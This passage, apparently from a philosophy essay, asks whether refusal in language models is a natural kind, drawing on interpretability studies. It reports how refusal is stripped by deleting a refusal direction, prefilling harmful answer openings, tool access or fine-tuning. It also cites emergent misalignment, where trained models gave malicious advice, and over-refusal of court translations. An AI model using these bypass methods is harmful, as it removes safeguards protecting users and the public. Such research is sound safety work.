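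Now suppose the company publishes the same weights. Some people will download them and delete the direction, so a researcher who wants to know what copies of this model do in the world has to include edited copies. The same cluster in the same weights could therefore be stable enough for one inquiry and too unstable for another. Slater accepts this consequence. He suggests that some types of cell may have a stable cluster of properties in a living body but not in a Petri dish, and would then be kinds only relative to the body.

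The invented counts show how much the setting can matter. In the version where the edit leaves recognition of harm intact, 95 percent of the models that recognize harm on the company's own service have the whole cluster. The figure falls only to 94 percent if one in a hundred copies in circulation is edited, but to 52 percent if half are. How common edited copies are does not settle whether they are relevant, though. Someone deciding whether to publish the weights needs to know what would happen if people edited them, even if few would, because a few edited copies could do a great deal of harm.

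Customers can still make such changes to a hosted model if the company sells fine-tuning, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Someone who steals the company's weights can do whatever a downloader can. Researchers studying the company's security should therefore treat direction deletion as relevant, even when those studying ordinary users should not.

Fields also differ in how reliable they need an inference to be. Slater thinks physicists expect the properties of an electron to always occur together, while biologists accept much looser clusters. A rule that held for nine models in ten might be reliable enough for someone choosing a model for a shop's help desk, but it would not be for someone trying to keep instructions for weapons out of circulation.

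A company could abuse this flexibility by declaring every successful attack irrelevant and then calling its models' refusal a kind. But the company doesn't choose what happens under the disturbances it picks, and Slater adds that people can pick badly. If users hold long conversations with a model, a company that leaves those conversations out of its tests will make poor predictions about its own product.

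He also thinks some clusters may be useful for any inquiry into the natural world, and suggests electrons as an example. By contrast, on the present evidence, refusal is at most a kind for people who study models that nobody can alter.

### Whether stability needs an explanation

For Slater, a cluster of properties can be stable without anything underlying it. He points out that a fact can depend on luck and still be secure. If a clumsy archer named Cletus won yesterday's tournament, he could easily have lost, but it will still be true tomorrow that he won. In the same way, properties might reliably go together without any deep reason.

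Kendig and Grey (2019), in *Can the Epistemic Value of Natural Kinds Be Explained Independently*, reply that nobody can judge whether a cluster is stable without some idea of what makes it stable. Biologists long thought that every lichen consisted of one fungus and one photosynthetic partner, such as an alga, and that the fungus kept a lichen's properties together. Researchers have since found that some lichens depend on three or more organisms. A biologist who held the older view would not have asked what happens when the third partner is missing, and might have called the cluster stable under conditions that would break it up.

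Research on refusal contains a close parallel. Qi and colleagues suspected that refusal depends mainly on how an answer begins, so they left the request alone and changed the answer's opening words, which often led the model to give a harmful answer. A tester who assumed that refusal depends on the meaning of a request would instead have tried paraphrases, translations and cover stories, and if the model had refused them all, she would have called its refusal stable. Qi and colleagues knew which disturbance to try because they had a theory of what refusal depends on.

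A mistaken theory of what holds a cluster together can also make a stable cluster look unstable. The Portuguese man o' war resembles a jellyfish, but it is a colony of specialized animals and lacks the nerve net that coordinates a jellyfish's body. Someone who thought only a nerve net could unify it would wrongly deny that its float, tentacles and other properties form a stable cluster. People who argue from removal might make a similar mistake if they assume that only self-repair could hold refusal together.

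Kendig and Grey describe their point as a friendly amendment. Once we know that something is a kind, we can explain its usefulness by the inferences it supports, without mentioning what underlies it. But to find out whether it is a kind, we have to make assumptions about what underlies it, and these may be wrong. Slater could accept most of this, since he agrees that discovering a mechanism often helps scientists establish that a cluster is stable. He denies only that the mechanism belongs in the definition of a kind.

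Other critics think stability alone explains too little. Martinez (2017), in *Stable Property Clusters and Their Grounds*, uses medical cases to argue that what underlies a cluster helps explain why scientists succeed in using it. Seo (2025), in *A new metaphysical picture of natural kinds*, recounts one of these cases, in which some patients with a common type of lung cancer respond to a targeted drug because their tumors have a mutation in a particular gene. Doctors could add "responds to the drug" to the list of properties that define this group, but they would have to look for the mutation to check whether the new cluster is stable.

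Lemeire, in *The causal structure of natural kinds*, accepts that clusters can account for prediction but thinks prediction is only part of what makes kinds useful. On his view, as Seo reports it, belonging to a kind explains a property only if that property has the same cause throughout the kind. Telling a patient that he has a "fever of unknown origin" does not explain why he is hot, because patients given that label may have only the symptom in common. Similarly, one company's model might decline a request because it detects harm, and another's because the request resembles examples from its training. Calling both "refusal" might then help us predict what the models will do without explaining why either does it.

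Seo tries to answer these criticisms by adding an objective relation between properties, the probability that they occur together across possible circumstances. Each field then decides how strong the relation must be, so one researcher might accept a probability of 0.7 and another require 0.8. But Seo treats the relation between particular properties as a fundamental fact. That is easier to believe of an electron's mass and charge than of declining and apologizing, which occur together in a model because of how someone trained it.

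For refusal, the critics are right that the underlying cause matters, even if it doesn't belong in the definition of a kind. A company that has tested its model on thousands of rephrased requests can predict how the model will handle another one without knowing why the inference works. But the company can't tell much from those tests about how the model will handle a new type of attack.

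## Whether removal takes all of refusal or only a part

The early removal experiments gave little evidence on whether the rest of the refusal cluster disappears when a model stops declining requests. If it does, refusal behaves as a unit. If the model still recognizes harm or keeps some of the wording of refusals, "refusal" may be one name for several things, and researchers should perhaps split the category. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, researchers tested this in several models, and some of the experiments also produced changes other than a loss of refusal.

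### Recognizing harm without declining

Jiachen Zhao and colleagues argue in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) that a model represents the harmfulness of a request separately from its own refusal. According to *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026), Zhao's team separated the two experimentally and found that the refusal direction mainly reflected surface signs of refusal, not the model's assessment of harm. Harmfulness is already readable at the end of the user's request, and refusal just before the answer begins.

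How separate they look depends on where researchers measure them. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

cos θ = (*a · b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|),

which is 1 if the directions *a* and *b* are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, compared harmfulness at the request with refusal further on in GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with public weights, and found a similarity of only 0.16. Rodríguez and colleagues measured both just before the answer and found them closely aligned in the models where they could estimate both. The signals may really merge by then. But a model also tends to refuse the requests that it registers as most harmful, so the two comparisons may simply have picked up the same thing.

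Reblitz-Richardson also traced moral content and refusal back through training, using copies of the OLMo models that their maker, Ai2, saved at many points in training and published. In OLMo-3 7B, three directions separate sentences with moral content from similar sentences without it, such as one about a customer who returns extra change and one about a customer who merely counts it. Reblitz-Richardson calls these directions together the moral subspace. Its similarity to its final form was 0.869 after 1,000 steps of pretraining and 0.999 by the end. The refusal direction had a similarity of only 0.155 to the direction between harmful and harmless requests in the pretrained model. Comparable random directions would rarely exceed 0.07, so the refusal direction had a weak precursor.

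The contrast between 0.999 and 0.155 overstates how differently training affected morality and refusal. The higher figure compares a late stage of pretraining with its end, so anything that had stabilized by then would score high. The precursor of refusal scored 1.0 on the same measure. Comparing the changes during post-training is fairer. The moral subspace's similarity to its pretrained form fell to 0.757, a rotation of about 40 degrees, while the refusal direction's similarity of 0.155 corresponds to about 81 degrees. Post-training therefore altered the model's representation of morality somewhat and created most of the refusal direction.

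This and Arditi and colleagues' finding that base models already distinguish harmful requests along the chat model's refusal direction can both be true. If the average activations on harmful and harmless requests were 100 units apart in a base model, they would still be 15.5 units apart along a direction with a similarity of 0.155 to that difference. That could be enough to tell the requests apart if the activations otherwise varied little along that direction.

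When Reblitz-Richardson deleted the refusal direction from OLMo, its refusal rate fell from 0.25 to 0.00, while its accuracy on 48 moral judgments went from 0.75 to 0.73, a difference of one judgment. On a set of requests that OLMo refused more often, the rate fell from 0.575 to zero. Qwen2.5 7B went from refusing everything in that set to refusing nothing. It also got three fewer of the 48 judgments right, a drop no larger than deleting a random direction might cause.

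These results make it likely that recognition of harm survives, but they don't test it directly, because judging whether somebody in a story acted badly is different from noticing that a user's request is harmful. Reblitz-Richardson also found that moral content was still readable from OLMo's activations after the deletion, but that check had given a perfect score at every stage of training, so it was unlikely to detect a partial loss.

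In Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, deleting the refusal direction only reduced the refusal rate from 0.900 to 0.475. It also lowered accuracy on the moral judgments from 0.75 to 0.604, whereas deleting random directions left accuracy at about 0.747. With the edit at half strength, the model already got four fewer judgments right, while its refusal rate was still 0.90.

### What refusal responds to

One explanation for the difference is that refusal in OLMo responds to less of what the model knows. To test this, Reblitz-Richardson used pairs of requests that look alike but differ in harm, such as help with embezzling from an employer and help with keeping the employer's books honestly. Copying activations from one request into the model's processing of the other shifts the model toward or away from refusing. Reblitz-Richardson then copied only the part of the activations that lay within the *k*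 main moral directions, and calculated

*R*(*k*) = (shift from copying *k* moral directions) / (shift from copying everything).

If *R* were 1, moral content would account for all of the difference the model registers between the two requests. The same calculation for moral judgment gives a comparison.

| Moral directions copied | 1 | 3 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *R* for moral judgment | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
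| *R* for refusal | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

Adding moral directions kept increasing the effect on judgment, but the effect on refusal stopped growing after three. Copying a single harm direction had an effect of 0.33 on refusal, about the same as copying any number of moral directions. So refusal in OLMo seems to depend on harm and hardly at all on the rest of the model's moral knowledge.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks in the table. It comes from 42 pairs of requests, and the 95 percent interval for the gap between judgment and refusal runs from −0.07 to 0.39, so there may be no gap. Reblitz-Richardson estimates that it would take about 140 pairs to settle whether there is one. The shifts were also measured in the model's activations, not in its answers.

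OLMo is the only model in which Reblitz-Richardson found this pattern by copying activations. In Llama, *R* was 0.85 for refusal and 0.79 for judgment. Refusal there seems to draw on moral content broadly, which would explain why deleting it harmed moral judgment. But this measurement came from an earlier layer, where OLMo's figures for refusal and judgment were also fairly close, at 0.43 and 0.53. The result for Qwen was inconclusive.

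The edit also affects what disappears. In GPT-OSS-20B, Reblitz-Richardson could not remove refusal with any single direction. One direction stopped 4 percent of refusals, another stopped none, and a third stopped 88 percent only by making the model incoherent. Even in OLMo, a different way of deleting the same direction raised refusals from 62 to 78 out of 100 requests. The model refused 33 requests that it had previously answered and answered 17 that it had refused, all in fluent text. So any claim that removal takes one property and spares another should specify the model and the edit.

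### What deletion takes besides refusal

Even where moral judgment survives, deleting refusal can change behavior unrelated to harm. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, had edited and unedited models act as research director of an investment fund, a task with nothing to refuse. Each model read a briefing and bet on whether a Warsaw stock would rise or fall in the coming week. Hardly anyone can predict this better than chance, so a consistent difference between two models would reflect inclination rather than skill.

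Across 21,600 bets, the edited version of Gemma 4 bet on a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the edited version of Qwen3 did so 7.4 points more often. Both differences persisted in weeks when the market fell. In the one sentence each model had to write against its own decision, words expressing risk or doubt fell from 3.68 to 2.73 per 100 words in Gemma and from 3.46 to 1.29 in Qwen, but words like "although" became more common. Stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.008 in Gemma and rose by 0.109 in Qwen. If deletion merely made models less inhibited, both should have become more confident.

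The study covers one task, in Polish, over 18 weeks in which the market mostly rose. All the edited models came from a single maker, who has not fully published the method. Only the change in optimism confirmed a prediction Fafuła had registered in advance, and the list of doubt words was drawn up after the experiment. Fafuła also did not test models with an unrelated direction deleted. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether optimism is connected with refusal or whether any edit of similar size would have changed the bets.

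The Swiss Federal Supreme Court uses language models to translate and summarize rulings, some of which describe sexual violence in detail, and the models sometimes refuse. Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, edited Llama 3.3 70B to stop this. Refusals on such passages fell from 6.8 percent to zero. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell by only 0.7 points from 81.3, but its score on TruthfulQA fell by 7.1 points from 71.5. The TruthfulQA drop is larger than in any model that Arditi and colleagues edited.

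The edit removed every refusal of one type of request but left much of the model's resistance to others. On the harmful requests in HarmBench, the share that produced a harmful answer rose from 14.5 to 55.5 percent, so nearly half still did not produce one. A different edited version of the same model reached 82.5 percent.

Such side effects have two plausible explanations. Directions overlap, so deleting one may disturb unrelated traits. Alternatively, refusing a request and rejecting a falsehood may both depend on something broader, such as a willingness to disappoint the user, in which case "refusal" would be too narrow a category. The opposite changes in confidence look more like accidental overlap. The drop on TruthfulQA appeared in every model in both studies, which makes a real connection between refusal and truthfulness more likely.

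### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can have much broader effects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. Afterwards the model also misbehaved on questions unrelated to code, for example by giving malicious advice or saying that AI should enslave humans. Fafuła cites this result as related to the changes in optimism, because in both cases a narrow intervention had broad effects.

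These bad traits appeared together although nobody had trained most of them, so they probably have a common cause. They were also easy to reverse. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reported that fine-tuning such a model on a few hundred benign examples restored its good behavior. This is a clear case of properties that go together but do not last, which Slater's notion of cliquish stability allows for.

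Refusal seems to be partly separate from that group of traits. Betley and colleagues compared a model trained on insecure code with one trained to accept harmful requests. The insecure-code model refused harmful requests much more often but behaved worse on ordinary questions. So a model can lose much of its good conduct and keep refusing, or stop refusing and otherwise behave fairly well. This resembles a double dissociation, which suggests that refusal has a cause of its own, at least in part.

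### One refusal or several

Refusals might differ from one another as well as from other behavior. In 2025, *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* reported several independent directions that control refusal, and also cones, which are whole ranges of directions that each control it. The paper also notes that directions at right angles may not be independent, because deleting one can change how later parts of the network process another.

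Joad and colleagues compared eleven categories of refusal. Some concerned harm, such as hate speech and help with crimes. Others concerned questions too incomplete to answer, or requests that treat the model as if it had a body. Each category had its own direction, and the similarity between directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Yet adding almost any of them made the models refuse nearly everything. The effects were alike partly because once a model refuses almost all requests, including harmless ones, one direction can't have a much stronger effect than another. However, they saw a similar pattern at lower strengths, though the directions for some categories unrelated to safety took effect more gradually.

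Deletion distinguished the categories better. After the direction for safety refusals was deleted, the models still refused roughly 30 to 50 percent of the requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond their abilities. Deleting a direction computed from all eleven categories worked better on a pool of prompts from every category, stopping 69.5 to 87.1 percent of refusals, depending on the model. So the categories have something in common, but it is unclear how much. In Gemma 2, deleting the main safety direction stopped only 1.8 percent of refusals in the same pool, which is hard to reconcile with the report that safety refusals collapsed.

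Admitting ignorance is easier to separate from refusing for safety. In *Two Refusals or One?*, Aaliyan found an average similarity of 0.049 between the ignorance and safety directions in Llama 3.1 8B. Deleting the safety direction reduced the rate of safety refusals from 0.98 to 0.16, but did not significantly change the rate of admitting ignorance, which was 0.82 before and 0.88 after. Deleting the ignorance direction had only a weak effect, so this is half of a double dissociation.

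Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, come closer to removing the whole of one kind of refusal. They compared harmful requests with questions about the model itself, such as a request to reveal its hidden instructions. Gemma 2 9B initially refused every prompt of both kinds. Disabling the features linked to harm reduced refusals of harmful requests to 55 percent and left refusals of questions about the model at 100 percent. Disabling the features linked to questions about the model reduced refusals of those questions to 35 percent and left refusals of harmful requests at 95 percent. However, most of the refusals lost to this second change became evasive answers, so the model revealed little more than before. Each group had at most 20 prompts.

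They also showed that the wording of a refusal can change while the model still refuses. Adding the harm direction to questions about the model's instructions raised the frequency of words such as "harmful" and "illegal" from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. With random directions of the same size, the frequency was at most 2.16. The model still refused more than 80 percent of the time, but its responses now mentioned preventing harm instead of introducing it as an AI assistant. This is a good reason to score wording separately from whether the model refuses, although the comparison used only ten prompts.

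The largest split appeared without any editing. Many models can now use tools, for instance to send email or change files. Rodríguez and colleagues gave eight models the same harmful requests in ordinary conversation and with tools for carrying them out. Refusal fell in all eight, by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points. It fell most in Llama 3.1 8B, which refused 94.1 percent of the requests in conversation and 9.6 percent with tools. Much of the drop occurred as soon as the tools were visible, even when the models were instructed to reply in prose.

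The models still represented harm when tools were present. A harm direction computed from conversations ranked a harmful request above a harmless one 76 to 91 percent of the time. But the harm signal had to be considerably stronger than in conversation before the models refused a request, and it came partly from different neurons in the two settings. Some of the 84-point drop may come from the scoring, since another model judged the conversations while the researchers counted actual tool calls in the other setting, but this is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

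### When to split a kind

None of this automatically means that refusal is several kinds. *Dissociable Realization and Kind Splitting* (Craver, 2004) examines the common assumption in neuroscience that a kind must be split whenever it is found to have two separate mechanisms. For example, the patient H.M. could still learn new skills despite his memory loss. Researchers concluded that skill memory and factual memory have different mechanisms, and therefore that memory is not a single kind.

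Craver compares this with a similar argument that has a stranger conclusion. After carbon monoxide poisoning, a patient known as D.F. could not recognize the shapes of objects by sight, but she could still put a letter through a slot. Conscious recognition and visual control of the hand thus have separate mechanisms, and the neurologist V. S. Ramachandran concluded from such cases that the unified self is an illusion. Craver objects that mice also consist of many separate mechanisms, yet we still treat them as a kind.

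Craver proposes, as one limit, that separate mechanisms justify splitting a kind only if they also differ in context and history. Context includes a mechanism's triggers and role. You can damage one kidney without the other, but both respond to the same blood and do the same job, so there is only one kind of filtering. Skill memory and factual memory pass the test because they have different triggers and uses, and skill memory evolved earlier. But passing is not enough to justify a split, since D.F.'s two visual systems also differ in context and history. Craver adds that a thing, such as a mouse or a corkscrew, can have a mixed makeup without being several kinds, but scientists classify activities more by the mechanisms that explain them. Refusing is an activity, so splitting it is a serious option.

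Craver does not discuss language models, but his test gives different results for different parts of the evidence. Safety refusals and admissions of ignorance should count as two kinds, even when both begin with "I cannot". The first depend on harm and the second on missing knowledge. They also serve different purposes, and developers have separate reasons to train them. The several directions that control safety refusals may be more like a pair of kidneys. If the same requests activate all of them and they all lead to declining, having several is redundancy within one kind.

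Refusals with and without tools are harder to classify as one kind or two. They depend on partly different neurons and occur in different settings, but Rodríguez and colleagues could not establish which stage of training produced the difference. If developers had taught the two separately, that would favor treating them as two kinds. If both came from the same safety training, which works less well when tools are involved, they would be better described as one kind that depends on its setting.

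Recognizing harm and declining seem to pass Craver's test easily, because a model can recognize harm when asked for its opinion, with nothing to decline, and much of its moral knowledge comes from pretraining. But they are successive steps in one process, not two versions of the same activity. A smoke alarm's sensor still detects smoke after you cut the wire to the siren, and this doesn't show that there are two kinds of smoke alarm. Similarly, the survival of recognition is a reason to distinguish the parts of refusal, but not by itself a reason to deny that they make up one mechanism.

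Another worry is that any split will follow human categories. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, point out that researchers usually look inside models for concepts people already have, such as refusal, while models may also use distinctions we have no adequate concept for. The eleven categories that Joad and colleagues compared came from existing sets of test prompts. Grouping refusals by what they share inside a model might produce different categories.

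### The five properties after removal

The evidence is uneven across the refusal cluster, and for one of the five properties there is none.

| Property | After deletion | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing harm | Probably survives in OLMo and Qwen; damaged in Llama 3.1 8B (Reblitz-Richardson) | The tests measured moral judgment, not recognition of harmful requests |
| Declining | Lost in OLMo and Qwen, roughly halved in Llama 3.1 8B (Reblitz-Richardson) | No single direction removed it from GPT-OSS-20B |
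| The wording of the refusal | Partly survives, since warnings fell only from 7.9 to 5.1 percent of answers (Wuhrmann and colleagues) | A warning attached to an answer is not a refusal |
| Carrying over to new phrasings and languages | Lost along with declining in four languages (Wuhrmann and colleagues) | One model and one type of material |
| Holding to the end of the answer | Not measured | A model that no longer refuses has no refusal to hold to |

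The loss of consistency across languages is weaker evidence of unity than it looks, because a model that never refuses cannot refuse consistently. To test whether refusal and this consistency belong together, researchers would need to remove only part of refusal and see whether the remaining refusals were spread evenly across languages. Refusals were already uneven before the edit. When Wuhrmann and colleagues had the unedited Llama translate the same passages into different languages, it refused 13.6 percent of the time for French and 1.9 percent for German.

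Individual refusals were not consistent either. The researchers sent every prompt to each of five models three times. Of the prompts that drew a refusal or a warning from a given model at least once, about two thirds did so only once or twice. So even an intact model refuses a borderline request only some of the time, and a researcher who tests each prompt once before and once after an edit may mistake random variation for an effect of the edit.

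Only recognition and wording could have responded to deletion differently from declining, and in most of the tests they did. Deletion therefore usually removes only part of the cluster. The exception is Llama 3.1 8B, where refusal and moral judgment weakened together. In the other models, an edit mostly affects the step from recognizing harm to declining. That step might itself be a kind, because interfering with it stops refusals on many subjects and in several languages at once.

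In the experiments with tools, models with intact weights registered harm without declining. Someone who wants to keep the broader cluster therefore can't dismiss these results, as they could the deletion experiments, by arguing that edited models are irrelevant to an inquiry about ordinary users. Whether a model recognizes a harmful request is thus a poor predictor of whether it will refuse once it can act on the request. Studies of models that use tools need to test recognition and declining separately.

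## Whether anything restores refusal, and whether restoration can be trained in

The argument from easy removal depends on refusal not coming back. It could come back on three time scales. Later parts of the network might make up for a damaged part while the model processes a single token. A model that has started a harmful answer might stop and refuse before the end. Or refusal might return when someone trains the model further. These recoveries may depend on different processes, so a model could show one without the others.

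### Within one computation

Most layers of a language model contain attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers disabled one attention layer in experiments on factual recall, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and might be expected to encourage spare capacity. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that several models also compensated for the loss of individual heads, but imperfectly.

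*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear case of restoration in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model usually continues with "Mary". Three attention heads help produce the name. The model scores the right name 2.57 higher than the wrong one, and disabling all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads take over. Disabling the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. The backups respond specifically to the loss of these three heads. When Gong and colleagues instead disabled other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the search that had found the backups no longer picked them out.

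This looks like active maintenance, but Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on. On their account, some parts of a network constantly push against others. If two people lean on opposite sides of a door and one steps away, the door swings, although the other person is doing nothing new. To test this, they weakened a signal gradually instead of deleting it. If λ is the strength of the signal, with 1 for the intact model and 0 for no signal, then the contribution of a later part should follow a straight line:

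*E* = *a* + *γλ*.

Suppose *a* is 1 and *γ* is −3. The part then contributes −2 in the intact model, −0.5 when the signal is at half strength and 1 when it is gone. A backup that switched on only after a failure would stay at −2 until the signal fell below some threshold. In four models that judged statements true or false, the contributions of 68 of the 81 later parts that Ahmad and colleagues examined changed linearly with the signal, and 52 of those opposed it. So did seven of the ten heads they could test in the GPT-2 example. They studied only one further task, measured at a single token, so the account may not cover everything researchers have called self-repair.

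For Boyd's purposes, how much of the behavior survives matters more than whether the compensation is active. A thermostat also follows a fixed rule, and we call it homeostatic because the room ends up near its old temperature. Most of the behavior survived in the GPT-2 example, but in the true-or-false task, reversing the signal in one or two neurons still removed more than half of the model's preference for the right verdict.

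Nobody seems to have shown self-repair for refusal. The closest evidence is Prakash and colleagues' report of refusal features that stay dormant until someone suppresses earlier ones. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), which compares recent models with their predecessors, notes that a model with stronger self-repair would keep more of its refusal after the same edit, but does not measure self-repair. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) pushed a single head in a Gemma model toward refusal and found that harmful answers hardly decreased. They consider this consistent with the Hydra effect. But the heads in that model all had similar effects on refusal, so pushing one might have achieved little even if the others had not reacted.

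Self-repair could also work against refusal. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) describes heads that suppress refusal in reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. Disabling these heads should make such a model safer, but it has limited success, and the paper cites self-repair as one reason. Any repair would restore the suppression, and the model would keep complying.

Deleting a direction also prevents the most direct form of repair. The usual edit applies throughout the network, so later parts cannot write the deleted signal back in and would have to use a different one. Llama 3.1 8B still refused about half of the harmful requests after Reblitz-Richardson's deletion. The network may have compensated, or a second route to refusal may have been working all along. Measuring what each part contributes before and after the deletion, as Gong and colleagues did for names,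 could distinguish these explanations.

### Within one answer

Whether a model goes back to refusing once it has begun to comply depends heavily on the model. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave four chat models the opening of a harmful answer. Mistral 7B continued with a harmful answer 95.8 percent of the time and Llama 3 8B 86.8 percent, but Llama 2 7B did so only 30.1 percent of the time and Gemma 7B 17.5 percent. Mistral was also the weakest without the supplied opening, answering 36.7 percent of harmful requests. The share of answers that were not harmful is an upper limit on how often each model returned to refusing, because some of those answers may have just gone off topic.

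More standard refusal training did little to help, and in Llama 2 it raised the rate of harmful answers from 30.1 to 64.5 percent. That fits the shallow account, on which such training mainly teaches a model how to begin its answer. Adding examples that start harmfully and then turn into refusals, one of the remedies for shallow alignment, brought the rate down to 3 percent or less in all four models. So a model can learn to return to refusing, but usually only from training on answers that have already gone wrong. Most models probably have part of what this recovery needs, since *Any-Depth Alignment* found that they still register harm well into an answer.

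Over a longer conversation, a model's professed views and its dispositions to act can recover separately. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) reports that questioning a proposition lowered activations along the refusal direction in 99 of 105 samples. Reaffirming the proposition restored the model's explicit endorsement of it, but the activations recovered only partly. Changing the activations restored refusal in 11 of 13 selected cases, but in only one when the researchers removed the part of the change along the refusal direction. The partial recovery depended on a reaffirmation, so it is not evidence that refusal recovers by itself.

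### Across further training

The argument from easy removal needs to show that refusal disappears under further training while older behavior returns. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, claim to have found something like this contrast, which they call elasticity. A pretrained model tends to keep its original behavior when developers try to change it (resistance), and a changed model quickly reverts when trained in the opposite direction (rebound).

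They measure this by compression. A model that predicts a text well can store it in few bits, because it can give short codes to whatever it expects. A token with probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits, so the length of a whole text is

*L* = −Σ log₂ *p*(*x*ₖ | the tokens before it).

If a model gives each of four tokens a probability of 1/2, encoding them takes 4 bits in total. If it gives each a probability of 1/8, encoding them takes 12. The compression rate is the encoded length divided by the original length. If further training raises a model's compression rate on examples of refusal, the model now gives those examples a lower probability. Ji and colleagues rescale the rate to compare datasets with different ranges of possible answers.

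Their theorem concerns a large dataset *D*₁, such as pretraining text, a much smaller one *D*₂, such as safety examples, and a still smaller one that somebody adds afterwards. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the changes in the rescaled rates for the first two as the addition grows, then, up to a constant factor,

|*D*₁| × Δ₁ ≈ |*D*₂| × Δ₂,

where |*D*| is the size of a dataset. Suppose a model has learned from 10 million pretraining examples and 10,000 safety examples, and someone adds 100 new ones. If the rate for the pretraining text changes by 0.0003, the rate for the safety examples should change by about 0.3, a thousand times as much. With a million safety examples and the same change for pretraining, it would be about 0.003. Ji and colleagues compare this to a stiff spring and a weak spring joined end to end. Both feel the same pull, but the weak one stretches further.

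The theorem leaves out the order of training. It treats the model as if it had fitted all the data together, with each dataset weighted by its size. Taken literally, this can't be right. If 10 percent of the 10 million pretraining examples contained a refusal and all 10,000 safety examples did, the combined model would refuse

(0.1 × 10,000,000 + 10,000) / 10,010,000 ≈ 10.1 percent

of the time, so safety training would have changed almost nothing. Real safety training does far more than that, presumably because it comes last and developers concentrate it on a few situations. The theorem may still explain why the smaller dataset suffers more from a disturbance, but it is not a realistic account of how models learn to refuse.

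The experiments don't rely on the theorem. To test resistance, Ji and colleagues saved copies of a model at successive stages of fine-tuning. They then trained later copies on the answers of earlier ones, and earlier copies on the answers of later ones. Going backward was easier, meaning the training error was lower, in all 27 comparisons across three models and three datasets. With Llama 2 7B and everyday instructions, the error was 0.159 going backward and 0.202 going forward. With safety data, the gap was usually smaller, for example 0.273 against 0.281. The gaps may exist partly because the earlier copies' answers were easier to predict.

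To test rebound, Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers, then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with the most safety training were the safest at first, but they deteriorated fastest and ended up less safe than the others. The decline then slowed, which they attribute to the models being close to their pretrained behavior by that point. Rebound was also faster in larger Qwen models and in copies of TinyLlama, a small open model, that were pretrained on more text.

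Models trained to write positive film reviews and then negative ones behaved in much the same way. Rebound seems to affect any behavior that developers add to a pretrained model, not just refusal, so it gives no special reason to doubt that refusal is a kind.

Training on unsafe answers is also a poor test of whether a model returns to its old behavior, because it teaches bad behavior directly. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used harmless instructions instead. The researchers ranked the examples by how strongly each would change the model's weights, then trained copies of Qwen 2.5 7B on 3,000 examples from different parts of the ranking. The success rate of harmful requests rose from 2.1 to 18.4 percent after training on the highest-ranked examples, but only to 5.8 percent after training on those from the middle. The highest-ranked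 examples also left the model's predictions closer to those of the pretrained model. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern.

But the strongest examples mostly had very short answers, which clashed with the models' tendency to answer at length. The drift therefore depends on the kind of answer the new examples contain, and may be partly a side effect of unlearning a chatty style. When Bach and colleagues checked whether these examples pushed the weights back toward their pretrained values, they found correlations of only 0.18 to 0.41, and only in the last layer.

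On one reading of elasticity, pretrained behavior maintains itself. It would then be homeostatic in the strict sense, and refusal would be a disturbance from which the model recovers. On the other reading, behavior learned from the larger dataset is harder to change, whatever that behavior is. The theorem isn't specific to pretraining, so if a developer somehow had more safety data than pretraining text, it would imply that refusal is harder to change than pretrained behavior.

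The second reading fits the theorem better. The word "elasticity" may also suggest more than the experiments support, because a stretched spring goes back when released, whereas a model does not change without further training. The experiments show that a little training can undo a lot of earlier training, which could be true without any force pulling the model back. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem assumes a particular distribution of data, that cost kept them from testing elasticity throughout pretraining and alignment, and that they do not know how much data it takes for the effect to appear.

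### Refusals that survive deletion

Developers may be able to give refusal a way of recovering, even if ordinary refusal has none. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suspected that short, uniform refusals leave a concentrated signal that is easy to find. So they fine-tuned three models on 5,711 ordinary exchanges and 4,289 longer refusals, each containing a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and the ethical reasons for it.

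| Share of harmful requests refused, in percent | Before deletion | After deletion | MMLU before and after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, original | 100.0 | 20.7 | 47.5, 46.8 |
| Llama 2 7B, longer refusals | 100.0 | 92.7 | 46.4, 41.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, original | 93.1 | 15.1 | 65.6, 64.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, longer refusals | 100.0 | 90.9 | 65.0, 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, original | 93.8 | 13.6 | 60.9, 59.6 |
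| Qwen2.5 1.5B, longer refusals | 100.0 | 96.7 | 59.6, 54.4 |

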